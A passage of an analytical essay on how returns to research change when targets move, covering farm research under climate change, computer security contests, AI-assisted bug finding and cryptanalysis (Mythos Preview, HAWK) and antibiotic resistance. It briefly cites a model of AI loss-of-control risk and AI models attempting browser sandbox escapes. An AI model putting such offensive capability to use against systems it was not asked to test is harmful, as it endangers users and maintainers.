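| 60 | 3 | 3.3 | 6% | 28% |
| 120 | 6 | 4.2 | 14% | 37% |
| 240 | 12 | 4.6 | 23% | 47% |

Against the fixed target, the first 15 researcher-years a year bring the best return and every later one brings less. Against the growing target, the first 20 bring nothing, and going from 30 to 60 multiplies the chance by six. Differentiating the formula with respect to r gives the gain from raising annual effort by one unit:

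gain from one more unit a year = (1 − 1/s)/(rw)

The 1/(rw) term is the familiar rule, written with annual effort. The factor in front is zero at the keep-up rate, 0.5 at twice that rate, and 0.92 at twelve times. The product is largest at twice the keep-up rate (s = 2), so returns to annual effort increase up to that point and diminish after it. A larger budget brings the usual diminishing returns, but it also lengthens the period in which work counts, and for small budgets this second effect is larger.

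This makes the choice between two problems depend on how much a donor can give. Suppose two problems match the example exactly, except that one receives 15 researcher-years a year and the other 60. The one-over-resources rule, applied to annual effort, makes the first four times as attractive. But a donor who can add one researcher-year a year gains 0.16 percentage points on the second problem and nothing on the first. A donor who can add 45 a year gains about six points on either. A donor who can add 105 should prefer the first, where the gain is about 14 points, compared with less than 12 on the second. Low spending is therefore still a reason to fund a problem if the donor can raise annual effort well above the keep-up rate, but it may be a reason for a small donor to stay away unless other donors will also contribute.

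The zero for the smallest budgets applies only to steady work. A field that spent several years' money at once could briefly get ahead of the target, which is one reason the timing of effort matters so much for moving targets.

The deadline defence still partly holds here. A single extra researcher-year given to the field at the start raises total effort at the peak by one unit, so it raises the chance of success by 1/(z*w), where z* = r/g is the total at the peak. For a field working at 60 units a year, z* is 300 and the gain is 0.05 percentage points. The peak acts as an unannounced deadline. Every unit that arrives before it has the same value, and later units are worth nothing unless the field can get back above its old record. But this defends the rule only for one-off gifts. Changing the annual budget also moves the date of the peak, and that shift produces the increasing returns.

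Budgets need not be constant. If annual effort itself grows at a steady rate h, then r/z settles at h and the yearly chance of success settles at

(h − g)/w

The yearly chance of success does not depend on the size of the field. If the target grows by 20% a year, a large field and a small one that both grow by 30% a year each have a 1.4% chance. If the field's growth rate, h, is below the target's, g, the field eventually falls behind, however much it spends. Funders who score neglectedness by the level of spending would learn more about such a problem from the field's growth rate.

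### A target that grows by a fixed amount

The results above depend heavily on percentage growth. Suppose instead that the requirement rises by the same amount c every year, so that D(t) = D0 + ct. The field succeeds when z − ct reaches D0. This net effort takes the place of z throughout, and the rule holds in its old form:

chance from one more unit = 1/((z − ct)w)

again as long as net effort is at its highest so far. The keep-up rate is now simply c and never rises. Any constant budget above c gains ground every year and succeeds in the end, though the end may be a very long way off.

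If the example field has the same initial keep-up rate, 20 researcher-years a year, but the rate stays constant, the five budgets in the table have chances of 0, 10, 23, 35 and 45% within ten years. The drift has little effect on the chance for the largest budget. There is still a dead zone below 20, but returns are highest just above it and diminish from there, so there is no longer a range of increasing returns. Anyone choosing a budget close to the keep-up rate therefore needs to know which kind of growth they face. That may be hard to learn from a few years of data, since slow exponential growth looks much like linear growth.

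Fixed-amount growth also produces an error in the opposite direction from the earlier ones. If a field puts in 50 researcher-years a year for 20 years while the requirement rises by 40 a year, its total effort is 1,000 researcher-years but its net effort is only 200. A funder who applied the rule to the total would underestimate the next researcher-year's chance of success by a factor of five. Most of the past work only offset the rising requirement, so the field is much less crowded than its history suggests. Raising the budget by 2%, from 50 to 51 researcher-years a year, speeds up net progress by 10%.

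### Published models that come close

None of the nearest published models combines an unknown threshold with a target that rises with calendar time. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) includes something similar to relative effort. It models a funder who builds up a stock of AI safety research that can depreciate, for example because researchers move to a new paradigm and older results become less relevant. The chance of a good outcome when advanced AI arrives is an S-shaped function of the funder's preparedness at that time, so more preparation raises that chance a little at first, then a lot, then a little again.

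An analyst who models a growing target as depreciating knowledge will overestimate the chance of success. Depreciation reduces the value of old work, but new work still counts in full. When the target grows by a percentage each year, a researcher-year in year five also covers less of the distance than one in year one. Suppose that the stock in the example loses 20% a year while the requirement stays fixed. With a budget of 60 researcher-years a year, the stock levels off at 300, and the chance of success is ln 3/w, or 16%. Against a target growing by 20% a year, the same budget had a 6% chance.

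In the model of an AI company in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the monthly danger of losing control of a system rises with the system's capability, and safety research scales it down. A regulator limits both the monthly danger and how long development may be delayed. In the main scenario, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all of the company's computing power on safety, so the work takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. The two limits are therefore incompatible if safety research falls below a threshold of 57% of the productivity Gan assumes.

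Like the keep-up rate, that 57% is a minimum, and effort below it can't succeed. Gan, however, treats the required knowledge as known and the productivity of research as uncertain. He asks what a regulator can guarantee in the worst case instead of averaging over a belief. His inputs come from a forecasting group's judgments, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but do not measure it.

### Farm research in a warming climate

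The best-measured example is American agriculture. In *Large increases in public R&D investment are needed to avoid declines*, Ortiz-Bobea, Chambers and colleagues (2025) asked how much more the United States would have to spend on public farm research to offset the effect of climate change on productivity by 2050. Farm research has little influence on the climate, so this target grows over time largely regardless of how much research is done.

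Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues measured total factor productivity, the ratio of what farms produce to the land, labour, machinery and other inputs they use. They explained its national level since the mid-twentieth century by the weather and a "knowledge stock", a weighted sum of the previous 50 years of public research spending. They tried many patterns of weights and kept the one that best predicted productivity. In that pattern, a dollar has its largest effect about 30 years after the government spends it. The fitted model implies that raising productivity by 1% requires a stock about 2% larger.

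A separate regression on year-to-year fluctuations estimated the effect of heat. Time spent above 25°C lowers productivity, and a uniform warming of 3°C would lower it by more than 10%. The team then applied these estimates to climate simulations for four scenarios. Productivity in 2050 is 7.8 to 13.1% lower in these projections than it would be under the climate of the 1950s. To cancel that loss, the knowledge stock would have to be 16.7 to 28.2% larger.

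The required stock would grow slowly, by less than 1% a year even if the whole increase fell between 2020 and 2050. Some of that increase makes up for warming that has already happened. Yet Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues find that research spending would have to grow by 5.2 to 7.8% every year from 2021 to 2050. Annual spending would then reach about five to ten times its 2020 level of roughly $5 billion. The additional cost over the period is $208 billion to $434 billion.

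The lag explains the gap, because all the formulas above count a unit of effort as soon as the field supplies it. When effort takes 30 years to reach its full effect, most of the money in a growing budget arrives too late for the deadline. The team also calculated the effect of a fixed supplement of $2.2 billion to $3.8 billion a year from the start. It would meet the same target for $65 billion to $113 billion, less than a third of the cost of the growing budget, because more of the money comes early. Even so, the supplement has to be more than twice as large as it would be without a deadline, because only about two-fifths of its eventual effect would arrive by 2050. As the study measures the stock, a permanent extra $1 billion a year eventually raises it by $1 billion. The target requires a rise of only $0.9 billion to $1.6 billion, so a yearly supplement of that size would be enough without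 a deadline.

This problem has no single keep-up rate. According to the preprint, an "infinite number" of spending paths would meet the target, and the required growth depends strongly on the date. If the date is 2100 instead of 2050, the required growth falls to between 0.3 and 2.2% a year. Ortiz-Bobea prefers the path of steady growth despite its higher total spending, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research report *Large-scale investment in research needed to maintain US agriculture*.

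Meanwhile, U.S. public spending on agricultural research has fallen. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Investment in U.S. Public Agricultural Research and Development Has Fallen* reports that it peaked in 2002 in real terms and had dropped to about its 1970 level by 2019. Straight Arrow News' *The hidden cost of dwindling agricultural research* cites a think-tank study that found spending in 2023 was 32% below the peak. With a 30-year lag between spending and its effects, farmers have yet to feel most of that decline.

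The estimates have some weak points. Productivity and the knowledge stock both rose for most of the period, so they could look related even if they are not. The team argues that theory settles which one drives the other, and a version of the analysis that removes the trend gives a similar though noisier result. Some earlier studies found that a 1% larger stock raises productivity by about 0.3% instead of 0.5%. With that figure, the stock would have to grow by roughly 30 to 50% by 2050, so the published requirement may be too low. Meeting it would only keep productivity at its 2020 level. Researchers also have to keep adding to the stock to maintain it, partly because pests and weeds keep changing and crop varieties that fail need replacing.

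The study supports the idea of a keep-up rate, but it can't confirm the formulas for the chance of success, because it contains no thresholds. Total factor productivity combines thousands of improvements in crops, livestock and farm management. In the fitted model, a country that pays for half of the extra research avoids about half of the loss, but a team trying to breed one heat-tolerant wheat might do half of the necessary work and have nothing to release. The same smooth national curve could come from many small, predictable advances or from a few rare breakthroughs whose timing averages out, and the best way to spend the next million dollars would be quite different in each case.

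Cotton-Barratt also analysed a field that contains many problems separately from a single problem of unknown difficulty. Testing whether returns increase up to twice the keep-up rate would require records of the effort and dates for many separate attempts at similar problems, including those that failed. A single national total for each year doesn't include this detail.

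## Targets raised by an opponent's response: computer security

When a bank improves its fraud checks, thieves spend more on getting past them, so the bank's next improvement has to be better than it would have been if the thieves had given up. Wheat breeders don't face this problem, because developing a more heat-tolerant wheat doesn't make the climate hotter. A bank that wants to know how much safety a larger budget would buy has to forecast how thieves will respond.

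### How strongly the requirement responds

The response elasticity, β, is the percentage by which the required effort rises when effort on the problem rises by one per cent. Let D0 be the difficulty if nobody responded, with a log-uniform belief between x and y, and suppose that opponents begin to respond once effort passes x. If β is constant, the difficulty that the defenders face is

D = D0·(z/x)^β

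They succeed when z reaches D. Dividing both sides by (z/x)^β, then by x, and taking logarithms leaves the unknown on one side:

(1 − β)·ln(z/x) reaches ln(D0/x)

The right side is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and w, so

chance of success by z = (1 − β)·ln(z/x)/w

chance from one more unit = (1 − β)/(zw)

When β is below 1, the 1/z form still holds, but with a smaller constant. For a problem with x at 100 researcher-years and y at 100,000, 1,000 researcher-years of work give a 33% chance of success if the opponent doesn't respond, 17% if β is 0.5, and 3% if β is 0.9. When β is 1, each 1% increase in work raises the requirement by 1%, so the work achieves nothing. When β is above 1, more work leaves the defenders further behind.

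The opponent's response also increases the effort a solution takes. A problem that would need ten times x if nobody responded needs 100 times x when β is 0.5 and 10,000 times x when β is 0.75.

When a funder compares two problems with the same β, the factor 1 − β cancels and neglectedness ranks them as before. But a field with β = 0.95 that receives a tenth as much effort as a field with β = 0.5 offers only the same return per unit of effort, assuming equal widths. Differences in β can change returns by more than the hundredfold range of tractability that most problems seem to fall within, because 1 − β can be arbitrarily close to zero.

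### Counting the attackers' effort separately

It is hard to guess β directly because it combines a fact about technology with a fact about people. A contest model separates them. Let S be the defenders' effort and A the attackers'. The defence holds if

S > θ·A^γ

where θ is an unknown number that measures how hard defence is relative to attack, and γ is the percentage by which the requirement rises when the attackers' effort rises by one per cent. With a log-uniform belief about θ, of width w and with a lowest plausible value θ₀,

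chance that the defence holds = (ln S − γ ln A − ln θ₀)/w

Differentiating shows that one more unit of defence adds 1/(Sw) to the chance, and one more unit of attack subtracts γ/(Aw) from it.

Suppose that θ lies between 0.1 and 10, γ is 1, the defenders have put in 400 researcher-years and the attackers 200. The defence then has a 65% chance of holding. One more researcher-year of defence raises that chance by 0.05 percentage points, and one more of attack lowers it by 0.11. If both sides double their effort, the chance stays at 65%, even though the defenders have put in another 400 researcher-years. To improve their chance, the defenders have to increase their effort by more than γ per cent for every 1 per cent increase in the attackers' effort, so the keep-up rate depends on how fast the attackers' effort grows.

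The one-over-resources rule still holds for defence in this model if the funder counts only S, the defenders' effort. Adding the attackers' 200 researcher-years to the defenders' 400 gives 600 and understates the return to defence by a third. If the attackers had put in 2,000 researcher-years, the same mistake would understate it by a factor of six.

If attackers raise their effort by ε per cent for each 1 per cent increase in defence, then β = γε. Engineers may be able to estimate γ from how people find flaws. Estimating ε requires knowing who the attackers are, what they want and how much money they have.

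### The ratio formula from economics

Economists who study lobbying, lawsuits and wars use a formula that looks quite different. Gordon Tullock introduced it in 1980 for competition over political favours, and Jack Hirshleifer applied it to armed conflict. In its simplest form, the defenders' chance of winning is

p = S^m/(S^m + A^m)

where m measures how decisive an advantage in effort is. Stergios Skaperdas showed in 1996 that this formula follows if, among other conditions, only the ratio of the two efforts matters.

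This is the contest model with γ at 1 and a different belief about θ. Replace the flat box for ln θ with a bell-shaped curve, the logistic distribution, centred on zero and narrower the larger m is. The chance that ln θ lies below any value u is then 1/(1 + e^(−mu)). The defence holds when ln θ is below ln(S/A), and substituting ln(S/A) for u gives the economists' formula exactly. Differentiate it and you get

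gain from one more unit of defence = m·p(1 − p)/S

The return is still proportional to 1/S, but it is now also multiplied by p(1 − p), so at a given S it is highest when the two sides have even odds. Forethought's log-odds model has the same p(1 − p) factor, but in that model each unit of effort raises the log-odds by a set amount, whereas here a given percentage increase in effort does. Hirshleifer also studied a version in which the difference between the two efforts determines the odds, which amounts to Forethought's model with an opponent added.

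Returns to defence always diminish when m is 1 or less. When m exceeds 1, they increase until p reaches (m − 1)/(2m), which is 25% when m is 2. A badly outmatched defender could therefore have a tiny S and still be a poor choice for a small donor, much like a field below its keep-up rate.

The formula also gives the response elasticity for an attacker who only wants money. Suppose m is 1, a break-in is worth V to the attacker, and the attacker sees S and picks the A that maximises expected gain minus cost. The best choice is A = √(VS) − S, and the defence then holds with probability √(S/V). For V = $1 million, the results are as follows.

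| Defence | Attacker's best effort | Chance that the defence holds |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $90,000 | 10% |
| $90,000 | $210,000 | 30% |
| $250,000 | $250,000 | 50% |
| $640,000 | $160,000 | 80% |
| $1,000,000 | $0 | 100% |

When the defence budget is low, extra defence draws extra attack, with an ε of nearly 0.5. Once the budget reaches a quarter of the prize's value, extra defence draws no further attack, and beyond that point the attacker starts to cut back. A constant β can therefore describe only a limited range of budgets. A shop defending its till may be able to spend past that point, but a ministry defending its secrets from a foreign intelligence service probably cannot, because the secrets are worth far more to the attacker than the ministry will ever spend.

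### What it costs to find one more bug

Computer security, unlike farm research, has records of many separate finds and the effort behind each one. The best come from fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of randomly generated inputs and noting which ones make it crash. For *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) used more than four years of processor time to test almost 300 open-source programs with two popular fuzzers. The largest group was 263 programs totaling 58 million lines of code. Another 25 programs each contained a known security flaw, so that the researchers could time its discovery.

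Within a fixed time, testers found about the same number of additional flaws with each doubling of the number of machines. A straight line on a logarithmic scale explained more than 97% of the variation. A steady increase in the number of flaws found therefore requires an exponential increase in machines. If a hundredfold increase finds five new flaws, finding the next five takes another hundredfold increase. In some programs, even exponential growth in machines was not enough to keep finding new flaws at a steady rate.

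Böhme and Falk simulated the use of many machines instead of renting them all. They took long runs and rescaled the time, treating a run sped up eightfold as the work of eight machines. This leaves out the overhead of coordinating real machines, so the required effort is higher than they estimated.

Finding the same flaws again takes much less effort than finding new ones. By the same rescaling, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what one machine finds in five hours and forty minutes. If defenders are slow to repair a flaw, an attacker with similar tools may need little effort to find it too.

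They attribute the logarithmic pattern to the wide variation in how hard flaws are to find. When they spread the flaws evenly over doublings of difficulty in their simulations, the straight line appeared. It does not appear if all flaws are equally hard to find, or if there is only one. Cotton-Barratt used the same log-uniform distribution to describe uncertainty about a single threshold, but here it describes a population of flaws in the code.

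The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson had derived the same pattern from theory in his 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*. He used reliability growth models, which engineers use to predict how often a program will fail after a given amount of testing. If testers fix every bug they find, then after t tests the chance that the next one fails is about K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. Engineers had long known that, in practice, software meant to run for 100,000 hours between failures needs at least 100,000 hours of testing.

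The formula in the body of the paper has a slip. Anderson writes the failure rate as the sum of e^(−E_i·t) over the remaining bugs, where E_i is the rate at which bug i causes failures. But that sum is the expected number of bugs left, which falls far more slowly than 1/t. To get the failure rate, you have to multiply each term by E_i. His appendix includes the missing factor. There he spreads the bugs over failure rates ε with density k/ε, which puts equally many in each doubling, and gets

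failure rate = ∫ ε·(k/ε)·e^(−εt) dε = k/t

The conclusion therefore holds. Adding up k/t over time also gives a total number of discoveries that grows with ln t, as in the fuzzing experiments.

### From bug counts to a contest

A short extension of Anderson's model connects it to the ratio formula. Let defenders search the code for S units of effort and fix what they find, after which attackers search for A units. A bug with failure rate ε survives the first search and turns up in the second with chance e^(−εS)·(1 − e^(−εA)). Summed over the density k/ε, this comes to k·ln(1 + A/S) bugs on average. If the bugs are independent, then

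chance that the attackers find nothing = (S/(S + A))^k

This formula is the same as the economists' formula with m = 1 when k = 1. For any k, it depends only on the ratio of the two efforts, so γ = 1 when both sides search the same code with the same tools.

For large programs k is well above 1, which puts the defenders at a disadvantage. With k at 10, defenders who match the attackers' effort have a 0.1% chance of keeping them out, and they need about fourteen times the attackers' effort for even odds. Halving k, by writing simpler or more careful code, would then help the defenders as much as doubling their search effort.

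Anderson gives a more extreme example of the defenders' disadvantage. In it, a system has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who has already spent a million hours has only about a 0.1% chance of having removed that bug. All of these bugs are equally obscure, so they do not follow the k/ε pattern, and the defender's first million hours hardly reduce the failure rate.

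The paper's main result is that making bugs easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally in the long run. Some people argued that publishing a program's source code helps defenders, because more people can look for bugs, and others said it helps attackers for the same reason. Suppose that hiding the code makes every bug λ times harder to find. Each test is then λ times less likely to hit a given bug. But if all the earlier testing was also λ times less effective, the remaining bugs would together cause λ times as many failures if each were as easy to hit as in open code. The two factors cancel, and the failure rate is k/t either way. In the contest formula, easier bug-finding multiplies S and A by the same number.

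Anderson also applied the model to operating systems in a later version of the argument, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. Windows and Linux each had about 50 reported vulnerabilities a year, though Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. He expected the extra testing to make Windows 10 to 20 times more reliable, and concluded that Linux must have better code or better testers. But his formula doesn't require this, because it predicts the same number of reports a year for two systems of the same age and initial quality, however many people use them. Twenty times as many users find each remaining bug twenty times as fast, but they have already removed so many that the next one is twenty times as hard to find.

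### When the past stops being a guide

Anderson made clear that the equal-help result assumes there are enough bugs for statistics to work, the bugs are independent, testers find them at random, and somebody fixes each one immediately. He compared it to a theorem that every well-behaved auction raises the same revenue, though in practice small changes in auction rules have cost governments billions. Such a theorem is useful because you know from its assumptions which departures to look for.

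New code is one source of added work for defenders. If all code gets the same amount of testing each month, month-old code fails 120 times as often per line as ten-year-old code. If 1% of a program's code were a month old and the rest ten years old, that 1% would cause more than half of the program's failures. Anderson suggests that software may settle into a rough balance, with each release adding enough new bugs to offset the repairs since the last one. Defenders would then have to keep working to maintain the same level of security, because of changes made by their own colleagues rather than by attackers.

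Attackers can also change suddenly. In the early 1990s, students in Germany could not legally subscribe to the satellite channel that showed *Star Trek*, so they worked hard to break its encryption. The security processors that protect cash-machine PINs had been in use for about 20 years when researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Many more attacks soon followed, and Anderson describes the technology as largely ineffective afterwards. There had been no published attacks before then mainly because few people were looking for them. In the contest model, A was small and then jumped, so a defender who judged safety by the years without an incident would have been badly wrong.

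The third departure is a change that makes search more effective for both sides partway through the work. The equal-help result applies only if search was always this effective, or if enough time has passed for new testing to far outweigh the old. Suppose k is 1, defenders have put in 900 tester-years and attackers are about to put in 100. The defence has a 90% chance of holding. Now a tool arrives that makes each new tester-year count for ten. The attackers' 100 count as 1,000, but the defenders' 900 were done without the tool and still count as 900, so the chance falls to 47%. To restore it, the defenders need the equivalent of 9,000, which means another 810 tester-years with the new tool. In general, if the tool makes search c times as effective, the defenders must repeat a fraction 1 − 1/c of all their earlier testing.

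That assumes a new tool only finds the old kinds of bug faster. It may also find bugs that the old tools almost never hit, in which case the earlier work gives even less protection. When Böhme and Falk asked security practitioners about their results, several made the related objection that the difficulty of finding a given bug is not fixed, and that a better fuzzer can reduce the effort by orders of magnitude.

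### Finding and fixing flaws with AI

In 2026, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and other AI models to search its own code. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026. The programmer Simon Willison lists monthly counts for 2025 that range from 17 to 31 and add up to 258, so Mozilla fixed more bugs in that month than in all of 2025. Some of the bugs fixed in April were 15 or 20 years old, and some were in code that people inside and outside Mozilla had already fuzzed extensively.

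Mozilla found 271 of the bugs with Mythos Preview for a single release and rated 180 of them as highly severe. But it also said that an elite human researcher could have found any of them, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. That fits bugs becoming easier to find better than it fits the discovery of a new class of flaw. The model above would predict a burst of finds followed by a decline, because the number of extra bugs grows only with the logarithm of the new effort, but one record month is not enough to confirm the decline.

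Other defenders had similar results. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the first weeks of a programme in which about 50 organisations used Mythos Preview on their own software. Together they found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 were real flaws, but that only 1,094 were high or critical.

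Repair has gone much more slowly. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's dashboard as showing that, by 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source maintainers and knew of patches for 97. By 2 November, it had disclosed 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share had doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known patch had tripled, to about 4,460. Even if all 629 patches fixed vulnerabilities disclosed by 22 May, three-fifths of those vulnerabilities would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

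These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic says it probably undercounts patches because maintainers often fix flaws without announcing them. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company also lowered several totals in November after discovering that many of its reports were duplicates. The Firefox figures are stronger evidence, since Mozilla counts bugs for which its own engineers shipped fixes.

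The slow repairs matter because Anderson's model counts a bug as gone once somebody finds it. Repairs to open-source software are now limited by the time of maintainers, many of them volunteers, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Companies that fix their own code have done better, and used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Firefox needed more than 100 people to write fixes for the large number of bugs found in it. A funder who scored "software security" as one problem would miss this difference. Another million dollars for finding flaws in open-source projects may add little to S, while the same money for maintainers could add a lot.

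A list of unrepaired flaws is a risk even if its owner keeps it secret, because different searchers find the same bugs. In *Anthropic Glasswing receipts*, the security company VulnCheck counted 18 findings that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. Attackers can find the same bugs too, and they have no reason to report them.

For that reason nobody has comparable figures for the attacking side. The nearest evidence is a test of ability. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulations of a multistage cyberattack. This shows that a comparable model could make attackers more effective, but not how many attackers have one or how much they spend on it. Anthropic at first restricted the model to selected defenders so that they could search for flaws before attackers did. In the tester-year example, a head start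 lets defenders do part of the 810 tester-years of work before the attackers' effort multiplies, but it helps only to the extent that somebody repairs the flaws in time.

Whether defenders can ever finish depends on how many flaws there are. The Next Web reports that Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, has called the defects "finite" and said that defenders can at last find them all. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that the number of vulnerabilities is unlimited for practical purposes. He starts from Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial behaviour. What counts as a vulnerability also depends on what a system's users want to protect, which changes.

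Spring's theorem does not rule out a proof that a particular program lacks a particular kind of flaw. Holley is probably right about any single version of Firefox, which has a finite number of lines. But Mozilla keeps releasing new versions, and it says it has not yet found all the bugs even in the existing code. Whether attackers have the resources to find the last bug matters more to the contest than whether that bug exists. Spring's advice, to distribute patches quickly and build systems that can withstand a flaw, makes sense on either view. Firefox provides some support for it. Mozilla had earlier changed the design to block a class of escapes from the browser's protective sandbox, and according to its logs, the AI models tried that route many times and failed. A design change can thus remove many bugs at once, an effect that no model of bug-by-bug search includes.

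### HAWK, a scheme whose flaw had always been there

Digital signatures let a computer check who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a new American standard for signatures that quantum computers could not forge. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when the model Mythos Preview found a weakness in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The person who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant mathematics. Anthropic published the result on 28 July 2026, and HAWK's designers then withdrew the scheme from the competition, according to NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*.

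The attack cut HAWK's effective key length roughly in half. For a small version that the designers had offered as a challenge, the estimated work of recovering a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The versions proposed for real use remained impractical to break. Doubling the key size would have restored the original margin, but it would have reduced HAWK's main advantage over its rivals, which was efficiency.

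The weakness had been in HAWK's design from the start, so whether the design problem got harder depends on the standard HAWK had to meet. If its designers had to produce a scheme with no such weakness, they never met the standard, and the experts had underestimated the difficulty. If they had to produce a scheme whose weaknesses no attacker could afford to find, the standard got harder to meet when the cost of searching fell. Practical security has mostly meant meeting the second standard. A judge told to "hire the best searchers that $100,000 can buy" would plausibly have passed HAWK in 2024 and would have failed it in July 2026.

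The same fall in cost made it easier for reviewers to learn whether a scheme is weak before anyone relies on it. They learned of HAWK's weakness while they could still drop it from the competition. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green thinks the timing could hardly be better, because the world is just choosing its replacements for older encryption methods. Reviewers had caught late failures before, as when researchers completely broke an earlier candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop. If HAWK had already been in millions of devices, the same discovery would have been a success for whichever side made it first, attackers or defenders.

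Green finds it worrying that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It combined known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, which suggests that other schemes may seem strong partly because reviewers have limited patience. But a proposed attack isn't useful until someone confirms that it works, and checking attacks hasn't become easier as quickly as finding them. The HAWK attack was easy to check because it runs in a few hours against the challenge version. Mythos Preview took a week to produce a second result, on the AES cipher, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct.

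The two results, which cost about $100,000 each, also give a rough test of the one-over-resources rule. AES has been an American standard since 2001, is the most widely used cipher of its kind, and may be the most studied. The work on AES produced an attack 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but the attack is still far from practical and works only on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. HAWK had received far less attention, and the work on it ended its candidacy. The rule would predict this difference, though two results that a company chose to publish are a very small sample. Green also points out that designers make ciphers like AES deliberately messy, whereas signature schemes need a neat mathematical structure that an attacker can study. HAWK might therefore have been the easier target even if both had received the same scrutiny.

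## Solutions that stop working: antibiotics and crop diseases

A widely planted crop variety usually has a commercial life of five to seven years before pests and diseases adapt to it. Bacteria adapt to antibiotics in much the same way. In both cases researchers solved the problem, but it came back. The formulas for rising targets and for contests cover only what happens up to the first success. For infections and crop diseases, the date of the first solution matters less than how much of the time doctors or farmers have one that works.

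### A problem that switches between two states

Suppose a field spends r researcher-years a year on a disease, and each researcher-year has a chance k of producing a working drug. While there is no working drug, new ones arrive at a rate of kr a year. Each drug then fails at the breakdown rate δ, so it lasts 1/δ years on average. Periods with a working drug last 1/δ years and periods without one last 1/(kr) years. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

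share of time with a working drug = kr/(kr + δ)

and differentiating with respect to r gives

gain from one more unit a year = kδ/(kr + δ)²

When effort is low, kr is small next to δ and the gain from extra effort is close to k/δ, whatever the budget. Almost every extra drug arrives when doctors have no other that works, so its full lifetime is added to the time they can treat the disease. When effort is high, the gain is close to δ/(kr²), so it falls with the square of effort, because most extra research happens while an earlier drug still works.

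Between these extremes, a 1% increase in effort lowers the gain by 2P%, where P is the share of time with a working drug. Under the one-over-resources rule, the gain would fall by 1%, so the rule holds only when P is close to a half.

For example, a drug might last ten years on average (δ = 0.1) and take an average of 1,000 researcher-years to find (k = 0.001). The last column of the table starts from the correct gain at 100 researcher-years a year and scales it in inverse proportion to annual effort.

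| Annual effort (researcher-years) | Average wait for a new drug (years) | Share of time with a working drug | Gain from one more researcher-year a year (percentage points) | Gain under the one-over-resources rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 9% | 0.83 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 20 | 33% | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 5 | 67% | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 91% | 0.008 | 0.025 |

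The rule overstates the gain threefold at both ends. It makes the poorest field look ten times as attractive as the middle one, but the true figure is 3.3 times.

These formulas include only annual effort, so a field that spent 10,000 researcher-years on drugs that no longer work is in the same position as a new field with the same budget, unless the earlier work produced knowledge that raises k. 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness by annual spending, which is right for this kind of problem, though awkward for a malaria vaccine.

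The share of time with a working drug depends only on the ratio of the discovery rate, kr, to the breakdown rate, δ. Halving δ therefore raises the share as much as doubling kr does, from 50% to 67% at 100 researcher-years a year. Doubling the discovery rate produces cycles of ten years with a working drug and five without, whereas halving the breakdown rate produces cycles of twenty years with one and ten without. The field then needs half as many new drugs as it does with the doubled discovery rate.

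All this assumes that k is known. Someone who knows as little about k as Cotton-Barratt did about D would give equal probability to each doubling of k. Averaged this way over a range that extends well to either side of δ/r, the gain is almost exactly 1/(rw). For instance, if k is between one in 100,000 and one in ten, the gain at 100 researcher-years a year is 0.11 percentage points, whether calculated by averaging or from 1/(rw). So the rule still holds as an ignorance prior when solutions break down, with annual effort in place of total effort.

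Few people need to be that ignorant about drugs or crop varieties, though, because both leave a record of launches and failures. Someone who can estimate P from that record can use the formula in another form:

gain from one more unit a year = P(1 − P)/r

This is the economists' contest formula with m = 1 and δ/k in place of the attackers' effort. Ranking problems by neglectedness puts their returns in the correct order if they have the same P, but the ranking can be badly wrong if P differs.

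### Keeping spare drugs in reserve

In the two-state model, research done while a drug still works is wasted. Health services can do better by holding a new drug back until they need it. McClure and Day (2014) model this arrangement in *A theoretical examination of the relative importance of evolution management*. In their model, doctors use one drug until resistance to it passes a threshold, then switch to the next one in reserve, if there is one. McClure and Day illustrate this with antimalarials, for which they estimate an average of 8.3 years between new drugs and a drug lifespan of five years.

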